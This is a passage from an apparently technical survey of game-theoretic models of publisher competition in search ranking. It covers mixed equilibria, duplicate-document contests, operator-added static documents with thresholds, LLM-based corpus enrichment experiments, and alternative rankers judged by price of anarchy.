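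The main difficulty is making the shares of a page sum to 1, and it limits what Boix-Adserà and colleagues could prove. For queries of equal value, they have a construction for any number of publishers, n, if the number of queries, m, is a multiple of n. The publisher sorts the queries into n equal groups, draws a random share for each group so that the shares sum to 1, and divides each share evenly within its group. For three publishers, another construction works for any number of queries from three upwards. They left open the case of four or more publishers when m is not a multiple of n, such as four publishers and six queries.

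*Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (Jayanti, 2021) replaces the list of battlefields with a continuum, such as the points on a line. A continuum can be cut into any number of equal parts, so the divisibility problem disappears and Jayanti finds equilibria for any number of players. His result is probably a reasonable guide to subjects with very many small queries, but it doesn't cover the case of four publishers and six queries.

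It is also less certain than it seemed that the unsolved cases have an equilibrium. Boix-Adserà and colleagues rely on a general existence theorem for games with discontinuous payoffs. Bichler and Ghosh point out that the conditions of such theorems can fail in the two-player game, and they prove the result they need for that game directly, but their proof does not cover games with more players.

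### Would a publisher randomise?

A mixed equilibrium assumes that publishers choose at the same time and cannot see each other's draws, but web pages are public and stay up. With four queries and p = 1/2, a rival who can read a randomly drawn page before writing its own can win three queries instead of two. To protect itself, a publisher would have to redraw its page before each of the rival's replies. Its documents would then change as often as in the cycle, but at random.

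Publishers also have little reason to randomise with exactly the right probabilities. If a rival follows the two-publisher equilibrium, a page with 1/m on every query earns m/2, the same as randomising according to the equilibrium. A publisher could write that page once, leave it unchanged, and lose nothing unless the rival noticed and stopped randomising.

It is also unclear how publishers would find these distributions. Bichler and Ghosh give a fast method for computing approximate equilibria when two players value the battlefields alike. Pollatos and Kontogiannis show that the problem is hard even with two players and two battlefields if payoffs differ between the players and come in several steps instead of just win or lose. They also cite learning methods for Blotto games that lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would do better on average by committing in advance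 to one fixed allocation. With more than two players, this is weaker than a Nash equilibrium.

Bichler and Ghosh construct a two-battlefield game that has an exact equilibrium when players must choose allocations from a grid. However fine the grid, one player could gain a twelfth of the total value by choosing an allocation between the grid points. A simulation of publisher competition that rounds emphasis to whole percentages could therefore settle on documents that would not be stable without the rounding.

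The mixed equilibrium fits best when many sites publish at the same time and cannot revise, as with previews of a single event. For pages that stay online for months, it is more useful as a benchmark for what readers lose when publishers cannot coordinate than as a description of how publishers write.

### One page for every query

The outcome changes if publishers, instead of having one page each, can add as many documents as they like at no cost, and the ranker splits ties by publisher, so a publisher with ten tied pages gets the same share as a publisher with one. Every publisher can then write a separate page for each query and put it at that query's peak. All n publishers tie on every query and receive m/n each. This outcome is stable for any number of publishers and queries and any p, because no page can beat one at the peak and a publisher that removes a page only loses its share of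 that query.

In this version, every stable outcome has each publisher at the peak on every query, because a publisher below the peak on some query could add a page there and gain at least a share of it. In the game with two publishers, four queries and p = 1/2, each publisher can do this with two pages, (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). The top page then always has half its text on the reader's query, compared with a third on average when each publisher has one randomised page.

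If only one of the two publishers can add a second page, it reaches the peak on all four queries, while its rival can tie on only two. The outcome is again stable, but the publisher with two pages gets 3 queries and its rival gets 1. A site that can give each subject its own page therefore has a large advantage over one that must fit everything on one page, even if both write equally well.

Splitting by publisher also removes any reason to add copies, because a second page on the same query would bring in nothing extra. If each document has a cost, publishers still write a page for every query as long as each page costs less than 1/n. But the ranker needs data on which pages belong to the same publisher.

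### When copies count separately

Now suppose the ranker splits ties by document. If a publisher has three of the ten pages tied at the top for a query, it gets 3/10 of the query, so publishing extra copies increases its share. This turns the game into a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a player's chance of winning a prize is its share of the total effort.

The result below is derived from the following assumptions and is not a published finding about search engines. All the documents are at the peak and compete for one query worth 1. Each document costs c, and the ranker does not detect or remove duplicates. Publishers can add fractions of a document, which keeps the algebra simple. If publisher i adds xᵢ documents and the total is X, the publisher's payoff is xᵢ/X − c·xᵢ.

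Adding slightly more increases the publisher's share at the rate (X − xᵢ)/X², so it keeps adding until that rate has fallen to c. If all n publishers add the same number x, then X = nx and the condition becomes (n − 1)/(n²x) = c. Each publisher therefore adds

x = (n − 1)/(n²c).

With two publishers and c = 0.05, each adds 1/(4 × 0.05) = 5 documents. Each gets half the query, and subtracting 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 leaves a net reward of 0.25. Five is still the best number when publishers can add only whole documents. If one publisher stayed at five, the other's net reward would fall to 6/11 − 0.30, or about 0.245, with six documents and to 4/9 − 0.20, or about 0.244, with four.

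| Publishers | Cost per document | Documents each | Documents in total | Spending each | Net reward each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 16 | 80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 32 | 160 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Halving the cost of a document doubles the number of documents, because the publishers spend the whole saving on more copies. Each publisher's net reward is 1/n² whatever a document costs, and together the publishers spend (n − 1)/n of the query's value. Readers don't gain from the extra copies either, because every document is already at the peak.

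The result is different if the cost falls for only one publisher. With two publishers, each one's share of the query equals the other's cost divided by the sum of both costs. If publisher 1's cost halves to 0.025 while publisher 2's stays at 0.05, publisher 1 gets two thirds of the query. Its net reward rises from 0.25 to 0.44, and publisher 2's falls to 0.11. Each therefore has a strong reason to adopt a cheaper way of writing, but once both have done so, each one's net reward is again 0.25 and they produce twice as many pages as before.

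If copies are free, the number of documents has no limit, because one more always increases a publisher's share. Research on bandit algorithms, which learn what to show users by trying items and recording responses, has found a similar problem. *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (2021) shows that under one standard algorithm, each participant benefits from registering unlimited copies of its items, whatever the others do. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (2023) studies how to remove that incentive when participants are unsure how good their own items are, and gives copied videos on YouTube and copied adverts on Google AdSense as possible applications.

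### Published models of volume

The closest published model, in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024), is of recommendation platforms. Each creator makes one fixed kind of content and chooses how much to produce. Creators share each user's attention in proportion to their output multiplied by a factor that rises with how well their content matches the user's taste. The platform controls how strongly the match counts. If every creator's cost rises with output at a constant or increasing rate, there is exactly one stable outcome. The Tullock contest is the special case with one group of users and equally good matches, so the theorem also implies that the stable outcome derived above is the only one.

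Yao and colleagues' model produces a "productivity arms race" when matching doesn't count at all. As matching counts for more, users get better matches, but beyond some point creators produce less in total. In simulations with 200 creators and 1,000 users, they scored each setting by adding user satisfaction to half the volume of content. Loosening an almost exact matching rule improved the score by more than 20%. But they count volume as a benefit in itself, on the grounds that users need a continuing supply of new material. Copies of a page already at the peak add nothing new, so the same race in search would be mostly waste.

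In the ranking game, tighter matching would not stop publishers from endlessly revising their pages, because all the tied pages match the query equally well. It would help only if the ranker could find a difference in quality between them.

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models competition between human creators and a generative AI system. In one version of the model, the AI does not choose its output strategically. How much it produces on a topic depends on how much humans have written about it, since that writing is its training material. Yao and colleagues prove that the human creators have exactly one stable outcome under certain conditions on how the AI's output and the audience grow with human content.

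Suppose the two-publisher example also includes an AI that always matches the humans' combined output, and the total audience is fixed. The AI then takes half the query's audience, and at c = 0.05 each human publisher writes 2.5 documents instead of 5 and nets 0.125 instead of 0.25.

In their other version, every creator can use AI at no cost. Content stays limited because a creator who chooses AI gets a fixed amount, which again depends on what humans have written. This assumption is reasonable if the amount stands for useful content, as it does in the model. It is less suitable for a ranker that counts near-identical pages separately, since one person could then use the tool a thousand times. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) does allow the volume to explode as the cost of AI content approaches zero. It also includes a harm that the Tullock derivation leaves out: every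 extra item makes it harder for everyone to find anything, and the producer does not pay for this.

Some evidence from the book trade suggests that volume alone can take rewards from other producers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that AI-written books displaced revenue and top ranks without competing on quality, and that books with no AI text also earned less per book in later cohorts. This looks more like the case where costs fall for only some competitors than the one where they fall for everyone and rewards stay the same.

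## Documents added by the search operator to stabilise the game

In the game with two publishers, four queries and p = 1/2, publisher 1 could win two queries by devoting 1% of its page to each, because nothing else in the corpus covered them. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz fill such gaps with static documents, a method they call strategic corpus enrichment. This leaves the ranking function unchanged, whereas Reinman and colleagues, for example, seek stability by designing new ranking functions.

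The operator aims for an outcome in which a publisher's page ranks first for every query. The static documents it adds matter only because a publisher that cut its emphasis too far would rank below one of them.

### From documents to thresholds

A publisher earns nothing for second place, whichever document beats it, so the static documents affect publishers only through the highest emphasis that any of them gives to each query. This maximum is the query's threshold, and a set of static documents can be summarised as m thresholds, one per query. To win a query, a publisher must give it at least as much emphasis as the threshold and as every other publisher does. A publisher that ties with a static document ranks above it.

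Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz note that the operator may not need to add documents. It could instead announce the thresholds and refuse first place to any page below them, just as an auctioneer can reject bids below the reserve price.

Converting thresholds back into documents is a packing problem. The shares in a static document also sum to at most 1, so one document can provide several thresholds only if their total is within that limit. Three thresholds of ½ need two documents, such as (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, ½). A threshold cannot be split between documents, because a query with a share of 0.3 in each of two documents has a threshold of 0.3, not 0.6. Three thresholds of 0.6 therefore need three documents, although they add up to only 1.8.

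### Two publishers and three queries

With two publishers, three queries and the classical ranker (p = 1), the basic game has no stable outcome. If the operator adds the two documents above, every query has a threshold of ½, and the publishers can write (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½). Each publisher then wins one query alone and shares the middle one, for a payoff of 1.5.

Neither publisher can improve on this. Publisher 1 needs half its page to keep query 1, and the other half is just enough to tie on one more query. To win query 2 outright, it would need more than half the page, so it would lose query 1. A slightly lower threshold would not work, because at 0.49 publisher 1 could write (0.49, 0.51, 0) and win both queries outright.

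### The same threshold for every query

Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz first give every query the same threshold, t, and find the lowest t that produces a stable outcome when the m queries outnumber the n publishers. This value depends on whether the publishers can together reach the peak, p, on every query, which they can if p is at most 1/⌈m/n⌉.

If p is within that range but too high for a stable outcome in the basic game, so that 1/(⌈2m/n⌉ − 1) < p ≤ 1/⌈m/n⌉, a stable outcome exists if and only if

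t > p − (p(k + 1) − 1) / (⌈2m/n⌉ − k),

where k is again 1/p rounded down. The formula comes from the trimming move that limits p in the basic game, except that a publisher can now trim its sole wins only down to t. However evenly the publishers share the queries, one of them must have at least ⌈2m/n⌉ − k sole wins, and t has to be high enough that trimming them all does not free enough emphasis to tie on another query.

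With two publishers, four queries and p = 1/2, the formula gives t > 1/4. At a threshold of 0.26, publisher 1 can no longer hold its two queries with 1% each. It must keep 26% on each, and the remaining 48% is too little to tie with publisher 2's 50% on a third. The even division, (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½), is now stable.

If p is above 1/⌈m/n⌉, publishers must win at least one query below the peak. A stable outcome then exists if and only if

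- t > (n/m)(1 − n/m), when m is a multiple of n
- t ≥ 1/⌈m/n⌉, when it is not.

When m is a multiple of n, each publisher can win m/n queries alone by placing an emphasis of n/m on each. The threshold then only has to be high enough that a publisher cannot move enough emphasis away from those queries to tie on another. When m is not a multiple of n, some publishers must share a query at an emphasis below the peak. Any spare emphasis would let one of them win that query alone, so the threshold must be high enough to leave them none.

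However many queries there are, the operator never needs more than n static documents, where n is the number of publishers. In the stable outcome, every query has a winner whose emphasis on it is at least the threshold. For each publisher, the operator can write one static document that gives each query assigned to that publisher its threshold emphasis. These thresholds fit in one document because the publisher's own document already gives the same queries at least that much emphasis.

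The table shows the theorem applied to the classical ranker, with p = 1. The last column shows how much the winners emphasise each query in the stable outcome that Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz construct.

| Publishers | Queries | Lowest threshold | Static documents | Winning emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | just above 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 10 | just above 0.16 | 2 | 1/5 |
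| 4 | 5 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1/2 | 6 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 20 | just above 1/4 | 7 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 100 | just above 0.09 | 10 | 1/10 |

Readers also do better in the stabilised game than when publishers randomise. With two publishers and four queries, the winning document in the mixed equilibrium gives the query only a third of its emphasis on average.

A threshold can also be too high. With two publishers, five queries and p = 1/2, a threshold of 1/3 lets each publisher cover three queries, and together they cover all five. If the threshold is slightly higher, each can cover only two. Each publisher can then give half its page to each of its two queries, which is better for most readers, but neither publisher wins the fifth query and a static document ranks first for it.

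### Different thresholds for different queries

A query that two publishers share may not need a static document, because each publisher's page already sets a minimum for the other. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz give an example with four publishers, five queries and p = 1. Publishers 1 and 2 both write (½, ½, 0, 0, 0), publisher 3 writes (0, 0, ½, ½, 0) and publisher 4 writes (0, 0, 0, ½, ½).

A uniform threshold of ½ requires three static documents. But only queries 3 and 5 have a sole winner, so the operator can drop the thresholds for the other queries and add a single document, (0, 0, ½, 0, ½).

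Their theorems for unequal thresholds concern the total of all m thresholds. If 1/(⌈2m/n⌉ − 1) < p ≤ 1/(⌊m/n⌋ + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, the total must exceed n(1 − p) − 2p(nk − m). For higher p, the required total depends on the remainder when m is divided by n.

| Remainder of m divided by n | Required total of the thresholds |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least (m − n)/(m/n + 1) |
| 1 to n − 2 | more than (m − n)/⌈m/n⌉ |
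| n − 1 | more than n(1 − 1/⌈m/n⌉) |

In the example with five queries, the total is 1, but the theorem requires only that it exceed 1/2. Lowering the total towards this bound requires publisher 1 to win queries 1 and 2 alone, and each pair of the other three publishers to tie on one of the remaining queries. Thresholds of 0.3 on the first two queries are then enough. The payoffs become 2, 1, 1 and 1, instead of 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The lower total here makes the payoffs less equal without reducing the number of documents the operator needs, which is still one.

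For two publishers and three queries, a direct check shows that one static document is enough, although the last row of the table requires a total of more than 1, which would mean two. The operator adds only (½, 0, ½), and the publishers again write (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½). Query 2 has no threshold, but each publisher still needs half a page on it to tie with its rival, which also has half a page on it. Every option takes up as much of the page as it did with two static documents, so neither publisher can get more than 1.5.

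The requirement is more than 1 because the theorem includes a small extra amount. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz's proof adds this amount only for publishers who win all their queries alone. The outcome it constructs has n − 2 such publishers, so the proof does not need the extra amount when n is 2.

The game can be stable even when the thresholds total less than 1. Suppose the only threshold is 0.6, on query 3, and publishers 1 and 2 write (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Publisher 1 wins two queries and could tie on the third only by giving it the whole page. Publisher 2 wins query 3 and needs 0.6 of its page to keep it, which leaves too little to tie on another query. Giving up query 3 to compete for the other two would also earn it at most 1. The outcome is therefore stable with a total of 0.6, so the theorem's condition is not necessary as stated.

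The proof contains an error in calculating how much emphasis each publisher must be forced to put on its own queries. The calculation relies on the publisher being able to expand into the query with the lowest winning emphasis in the game, but the publisher may already be winning that query. The published totals are therefore better read as sufficient amounts than as proven minimums.

### What readers gain and lose

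Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz measure user welfare by the worst-served query, the one whose winning emphasis is furthest from the peak, and count that distance as a loss. This measure suits a subject with several aspects that all need coverage, such as the Olympics. The measure gives no weight to how many people enter each query, so a gain for thousands of readers does not count if one rare query is still poorly served.

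By this measure, the stable outcomes constructed for uniform thresholds are the best possible if publishers are to win every query. When p is above 1/⌈m/n⌉, at least one publisher has to win ⌈m/n⌉ queries, and no page can give each of those queries more than 1/⌈m/n⌉. The constructed outcomes reach that level on every query.

Unequal thresholds can leave readers worse off. With two publishers, four queries and p = 1, thresholds of (⅓, 0, 0, ⅓) fit in one static document and make the publisher documents (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) stable. A uniform threshold needs two static documents, but it allows every reader to get a page with half its text on the query instead of a third. If static documents are easy to write, the uniform threshold seems better.

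A uniform threshold guarantees only that the winning page's emphasis on each query reaches the threshold. With four queries and a threshold of 0.35, the pages (0.35, 0.65, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.35, 0.65) are stable, because no publisher can give three queries an emphasis of 0.35 each on one page. Readers of the first and third queries get 0.35, while an even division would give them 0.5. An operator can rule this out by raising the threshold to 0.5, which still requires only two static documents.

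### Whether publishers reach the stable outcome

Publishers may cycle even when a stable outcome exists, as Nachimovsky and Raiber showed for the basic game. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz prove that, with a high enough uniform threshold, best-response dynamics always settle if p > 1/(⌊m/n⌋ + 1) and all publishers are "fair".

Fairness applies only when a publisher has several equally good replies. The publisher picks one that lowers nobody else's payoff, if there is one. Otherwise, it finds the lowest payoff that each reply would leave among the publishers harmed by that reply, and picks the reply for which this payoff is highest.

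For example, in a game with two publishers, four queries, p = 1 and a threshold of 0.4, neither publisher can win more than two queries. Publisher 1 has (0.45, 0.55, 0, 0) and wins queries 1 and 2. Publisher 2 has (0, 0.45, 0.55, 0) and wins only query 3. Neither publisher has written about query 4, so a static document ranks first for it.

Publisher 2 can get a second query by moving to (0, 0, ½, ½), which claims query 4. Both publishers then have two queries and neither wants to move. Publisher 2 can do equally well with (0.55, 0, 0.45, 0), which takes query 1 from publisher 1. Publisher 1 is then in the position publisher 2 was in and may respond the same way. They can go on taking queries from each other indefinitely while query 4 stays unclaimed. A fair publisher chooses the first move and takes query 4.

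When m is a multiple of n, fair publishers settle within n moves. The proof requires a threshold above 1/(m/n + 1), so that no publisher can win more than m/n queries. The other n − 1 publishers then hold at most m − m/n queries, so at least m/n are free for the publisher whose turn it is. That publisher takes m/n of them without harming anyone and never has a reason to move again.

When m is not a multiple of n, a publisher may have to take queries from others. Its first move can give another publisher a reason to revise, but its later moves cannot give a reason to any publisher that had none before. The process therefore ends after a number of moves of order min{m, n²}. One bound in the proof is n(n + 3)/2 moves, or 65 for ten publishers. The required threshold is again 1/⌈m/n⌉, as it is for a stable outcome to exist.

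Acting fairly does not reduce a publisher's immediate payoff, but a real publisher might prefer to harm a competitor, or might not know what its move would leave the others with. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz therefore give a simpler rule that leads to the same convergence result. A publisher first claims queries on which no other publisher reaches the threshold. If it needs more, it takes them from whichever eligible publisher is winning the most. To follow the rule, it must know who wins each query and with what score. The rankings show who comes first, but search engines do not normally publish the scores.

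### Where cycles remain

A threshold high enough for a stable outcome to exist may be too low to ensure that publishers reach it. With two publishers, four queries and p = 1, the threshold must be above 1/4 for a stable outcome to exist and above 1/3 to ensure that publishers reach one.

Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz give an example at exactly 1/3. Publisher 1 starts with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and publisher 2 with (0, 0, ½, ⅓), and each wins two queries. Publisher 1 is losing query 3, so it moves its share from there to query 4, where it ties. Publisher 2 responds with (0, 0, ⅓, ½) and wins query 4 outright. The documents are now the same as at the start, but with queries 3 and 4 swapped. Fair publishers can make both moves.

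In this game, two static documents are enough at either threshold. With ten publishers and twenty queries, the operator would need ten static documents at the higher threshold, compared with seven at the lower.

The convergence theorem also does not cover lower values of p. With two publishers, three queries, p = 1/2 and a threshold of 0.49, suppose the pages are (0.49, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.49). Publisher 1 wins queries 1 and 3. Publisher 2 then switches to (0.5, 0.49, 0), which takes query 1 and keeps query 2. Publisher 1 is left with one query and can respond in the same way, so the switching continues in a cycle.

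The cycle depends on the gap between the threshold and the peak. If the operator raises the threshold to 1/2, no publisher can overtake a rival by a percentage point, and writing a page amounts to choosing two queries. This version is a potential game, whose potential is the sum over all queries of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/h, where h is the number of publishers at the peak for that query. Each revision raises the potential by exactly what the moving publisher gains, and there are finitely many choices, so the revisions must stop. The same argument works whenever p is at most 1/⌈m/n⌉, and it doesn't require fairness. The argument is standard for potential games but doesn't appear in the paper by Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, who say only that lower peaks may prevent convergence.

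Publishers' best responses can also cycle when thresholds are unequal. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz give an example with two publishers, six queries and p = 1, where four queries have thresholds of 1/4 and two have none. A stable outcome exists, but three best responses can produce a rearrangement of the starting documents. They conclude that with unequal thresholds, the operator would have to tell publishers how to divide their pages. That is a much bigger intervention than adding a document, and publishers would have to trust the advice.

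### What the operator has to know

The operator needs to know n, m and the peak p. The peak is probably the least demanding of these, because a rough estimate is enough. Once p is above 1/⌈m/n⌉, the required threshold no longer depends on it. The operator also designed the ranker and, unlike publishers, can test documents against it before publishing them.

Mistakes about the number of publishers matter more. Suppose p = 1 and an operator counts three publishers for six queries when there are really two. A threshold of 1/2 would suit three publishers, but two can cover only four of the queries, so static documents rank first for the other two queries. The same happens if one of three publishers leaves, so an operator would have to revise its static documents as publishers enter and leave.

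The operator may also miss a query. Suppose two publishers face five queries with p = 1, but the operator has set thresholds of 1/2 on only four of them. Each publisher can fill its page with two of the four and still share the fifth query, on which nobody has written anything. Neither can gain by writing about the fifth query, because it would have to give up one of the others. With thresholds of 0.35, each publisher would have 30% of its page left for the fifth query. High thresholds protect the listed queries but leave publishers less room to cover unlisted ones. People word their searches in too many ways to list them all, so the method seems better suited to a fixed set of categories on a shopping site than to the open Web.

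The rule for ties is also essential in some cases. If static documents got an equal share of first place when they tied in the example with two publishers and three queries, publisher 1 would get only half of query 1 at an emphasis of 1/2. It would have to exceed 1/2 to win the query outright, and could then no longer tie on query 2. Lowering the threshold slightly would not restore the outcome, because publisher 1 would again have emphasis left over. The operator knows which documents are its own and can easily favour the others, but the ranker then no longer treats all documents alike. This weakens the claim that enrichment leaves the ranking method unchanged.

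Readers will see static documents even if these never rank first in the stable outcome, because they can rank first while publishers are still revising and second afterwards. A page that only serves to hold a threshold could therefore waste readers' time.

Publishers who don't know the ranking function may imitate documents that the search operator adds. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) tested this with 100 students, who revised short texts for bonus marks over five rounds. In some of the competitions, the researchers planted a document and kept it in first place whatever its score. For the query "barbados", where the searcher wanted the island's history, one planted text was an irrelevant description of two pirates. The students' texts became sharply less relevant in competitions with irrelevant planted documents. When the planted texts averaged about 30 words, the students'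 texts also got shorter.

Goren and Tennenholtz forced their documents into first place, whereas the theory of static documents assumes that publishers know the ranker and end up above the operator's documents. The experiment therefore does not test corpus enrichment. It does suggest that the operator should avoid having its documents rank first for long, and that their content matters, even though the theory treats each document as a list of numbers. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz present proofs and worked examples, but they did not run a competition between people to see how publishers would respond to thresholds.

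### Documents that are meant to be found

Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, use the same term for nearly the opposite proposal. They add documents written by language models for users, or systems that generate answers, to retrieve. They aim to improve search results for a given corpus, and their experiments do not model how publishers would react.

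GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote one short document for each query in two standard test collections, with 53 and 76 queries. Some prompts gave the model only the query, while others asked it to rewrite one relevant document or summarise two or three. Crowd workers judged 72% to 100% of the new documents relevant, depending on the collection and method.

The generated documents ranked well. In the smaller collection, under a standard word-matching ranker, their median rank was below 20 for most methods, compared with 309 for existing relevant documents. This comparison overstates the advantage of the generated documents, because it sets one document per query against the middle of a long list. The best existing relevant document for each query had a median rank of 2. nDCG@10 is a better measure. It scores the first ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to relevant documents near the top. In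 the larger collection, it rose from 0.377 to as much as 0.452 under one neural ranker.

Zur and colleagues also checked whether the corpus supported the claims in the new documents. When the models summarised two or three relevant documents, other documents in the corpus supported more than 90% of the sentences. The figures were lower when the models wrote from the query alone. Summaries therefore seem safer, although a sentence supported by the corpus can still be false if the corpus is wrong.

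The gains were larger for generated answers. On 3,610 questions from Google users, Llama 2 answered 35.2% correctly when it received five passages from Wikipedia, and 57.3% when rewritten passages were added to the corpus. For Llama 3, the best result was 49.3%, up from 38.3%. But the researchers chose source passages that contained the correct answer, which an operator could not do for a new question, so these results show how much enrichment could help if the operator already knew which passages to use.

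Enrichment of this kind can also reduce the credit that human publishers receive. Zur and colleagues measured how often the passage chosen as evidence supported the generated answer. With Llama 2 and rewritten passages, the share rose from 43.0% to 74.5%. When the human-written sources of the new passages replaced them as evidence, the share was 39.6%, slightly lower than before enrichment. With Llama 3 and summaries of three documents, the share after the same replacement was 48.6%, up from 46.0% before enrichment, so the loss does not always occur.

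When a static document wins a query, publishers can no longer earn the reward for that query. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz design their method so that this cannot happen, though they suggest that future work could allow a few high-quality static documents to win. Zur and colleagues see less difficulty with adding documents inside a company that owns its whole corpus than on the Web, where many publishers are responsible for their own pages. They leave open whether search engines should become content creators, but note that those that generate answers already are in some sense.

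More recent evidence supports adding documents where retrieval is known to fail. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for people, places and other entities that neural rankers consistently miss. They measured how often each entity appeared in the top 50 results for related queries, and trained a small model to predict that rate before the documents entered the index. Where the predicted rate was low, they added versions of the document with background from Wikipedia alongside the original. Across three benchmarks and eight rankers, nDCG@10 rose by an average of 4.5 points on a scale of 100.

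Adding machine-written text that doesn't target a particular query can make retrieval worse. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) had small language models write texts for given patent categories, mainly to train classifiers. When they added the same texts to a search corpus, nDCG@10 fell by 25% to 37%. Only one of their four kinds of prompt asked for ordinary patent style, but the score still fell by more than a quarter when they added only the texts from that prompt. Their test counted two patents as relevant if they shared enough category labels, which is a rough substitute for a real patent search. Their texts also differ from those of Zur and colleagues, who wrote each document for a query they already had.

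## Other ranking rules: random, proportional and diversified

An operator who does not want to add static documents can change the ranker instead. Most alternatives to the PRP produce somewhat less relevant results from today's documents. The argument for them is that publishers will respond by covering more topics, or will eventually stop changing their documents.

### What crowding costs

The price of anarchy is the best possible total benefit to readers divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Take the game of Ben Basat and colleagues with two publishers and one topic per page, and suppose two thirds of queries are about events and one third are about venues. If both publishers write about events, each gets 1/3 of all queries. Switching to venues would also bring a publisher 1/3, so neither gains by switching. Both writing about events is therefore an equilibrium, although the third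 of queries about venues have no relevant page. Readers get 2/3 of the best possible total, so the price of anarchy is 1.5.

With these shares, writing on different topics is also an equilibrium. The price of anarchy measures only the worst equilibrium, so 1.5 is an upper bound on the loss rather than a prediction. If more than two thirds of queries are about events, crowding is the only equilibrium, but fewer readers are left without a page, so the ratio falls, reaching 1.25 when the share is 80%.

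No other ranker can do better than 1.5 when the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. A ranker that treats equal pages equally must still give 1/3 to each publisher crowded onto the larger topic. A publisher who leaves for venues can earn at most that whole topic, which the PRP already gives it. Another ranker could only make leaving less attractive, by sometimes putting irrelevant pages first. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that with two topics no ranker beats the PRP for any split of the queries, so the operator has no trade-off to make in this setting.

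### Pages that cover two topics

The PRP can stop being optimal when a page may cover both topics equally. Let c be the value a reader gets from such a page, where a page entirely on the reader's topic is worth 1. The reader loses 1 − c to the effort of finding the relevant half.

Under the PRP, a page only about events outranks a mixed page for events queries. If one publisher writes about events, a rival with a mixed page wins only the venues queries and earns c/3. This is never more than the 1/3 it gets by crowding onto events, so crowding remains stable and the price of anarchy is still 1.5.

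Ben Basat and colleagues propose a ranker that puts the mixed page first for events queries with probability 1 − 3c/(2(1 + c)), which makes the two publishers' payoffs equal. If c is 0.9, the mixed page comes first for 29% of events queries. Its publisher then earns 0.47, compared with 0.33 from crowding, so crowding is no longer stable. In the worst remaining equilibrium, both publishers randomise between an events page and a mixed page, and readers get 0.91. The price of anarchy falls from 1.5 to about 1.10, and it approaches 1 as c approaches 1.

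Today's readers lose little from randomisation in this example. With one events page and one mixed page in the corpus, readers get 0.967 under the PRP and 0.947 under the randomised ranker. But the mixed page might not exist under the PRP, because its publisher would have no reason to write it.

The method depends on mixed pages being nearly as useful as specialised ones. If c is at most 1/3, Ben Basat and colleagues prove that no ranker can guarantee less than 1.5, and the PRP achieves 1.5.

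### Publishers who write unequally well

The PRP does worse when publishers differ in skill. Suppose the two topics are equally popular and payoffs equal page quality. Publisher 1 can write a page of quality 1 on events or 0.99 on venues. Publisher 2 can write one of quality 0.98 on events but only 0.01 on venues. Under the PRP, publisher 1 writes on events, because it will win there whatever its rival does. Publisher 2 then writes on venues, and readers get 1.01 in total. If publisher 1 wrote on venues and publisher 2 on events, readers would get 1.97.

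Ben Basat and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy under the PRP can come arbitrarily close to 2 in games like this, but cannot exceed 2 if all quality values differ. They propose choosing at random between pages of similar quality. With two publishers, the ranker picks each page with equal probability if the weaker one has at least 68.2% of the stronger one's quality. In the example, publisher 1 would get only 0.5 from sharing events under this rule, so it moves to venues, where it gets 0.99, and readers get the full 1.97.

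For two publishers and any number of topics, the coin flip keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1.683. In the short term, however, it may give a reader a page almost a third worse than the best one. When two pages are just close enough for the coin flip to apply, the average loss is about 16%.

| Setting with two publishers | PRP guarantees | Best guarantee found | No ranker can guarantee less than |
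|---|---|---|---|
| One topic per page, equal skill | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mixed pages allowed, c at most 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mixed pages allowed, c near 1, query shares 2/3 and 1/3 | 1.5 | close to 1 | 1 |
| One topic per page, unequal skill | 2 | 1.683 | 1.5 |

The limit in the last row applies to rankers that evaluate only the pages publishers have written on the topic. Without that restriction, an operator could assign each publisher a topic and put an irrelevant page first whenever a publisher disobeyed. In theory, this would produce the best possible corpus, but the operator would in effect be telling publishers what to write.

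### Why publishers settle when they choose topics

The one-topic game with equal skill always has a stable outcome in pure strategies, whereas the multiple-query game has none for many combinations of publishers, queries and peak value. In the one-topic game, a publisher can join a rival on a topic but cannot overtake it, so its payoff depends only on the topic and on how many others have chosen it. Economists call this a congestion game. It has the same kind of potential as the game with thresholds at the peak, with each topic weighted by its share of queries. In the multiple-query game, a publisher can win outright by moving 1% of its page from one query to another.

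Unequal skill removes this simple structure, since a better writer can now overtake a worse one. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, prove that publishers under the PRP still always reach a stable outcome if they revise one at a time and every revision raises the reviser's payoff. Publishers can move in any order and need not pick the best available move.

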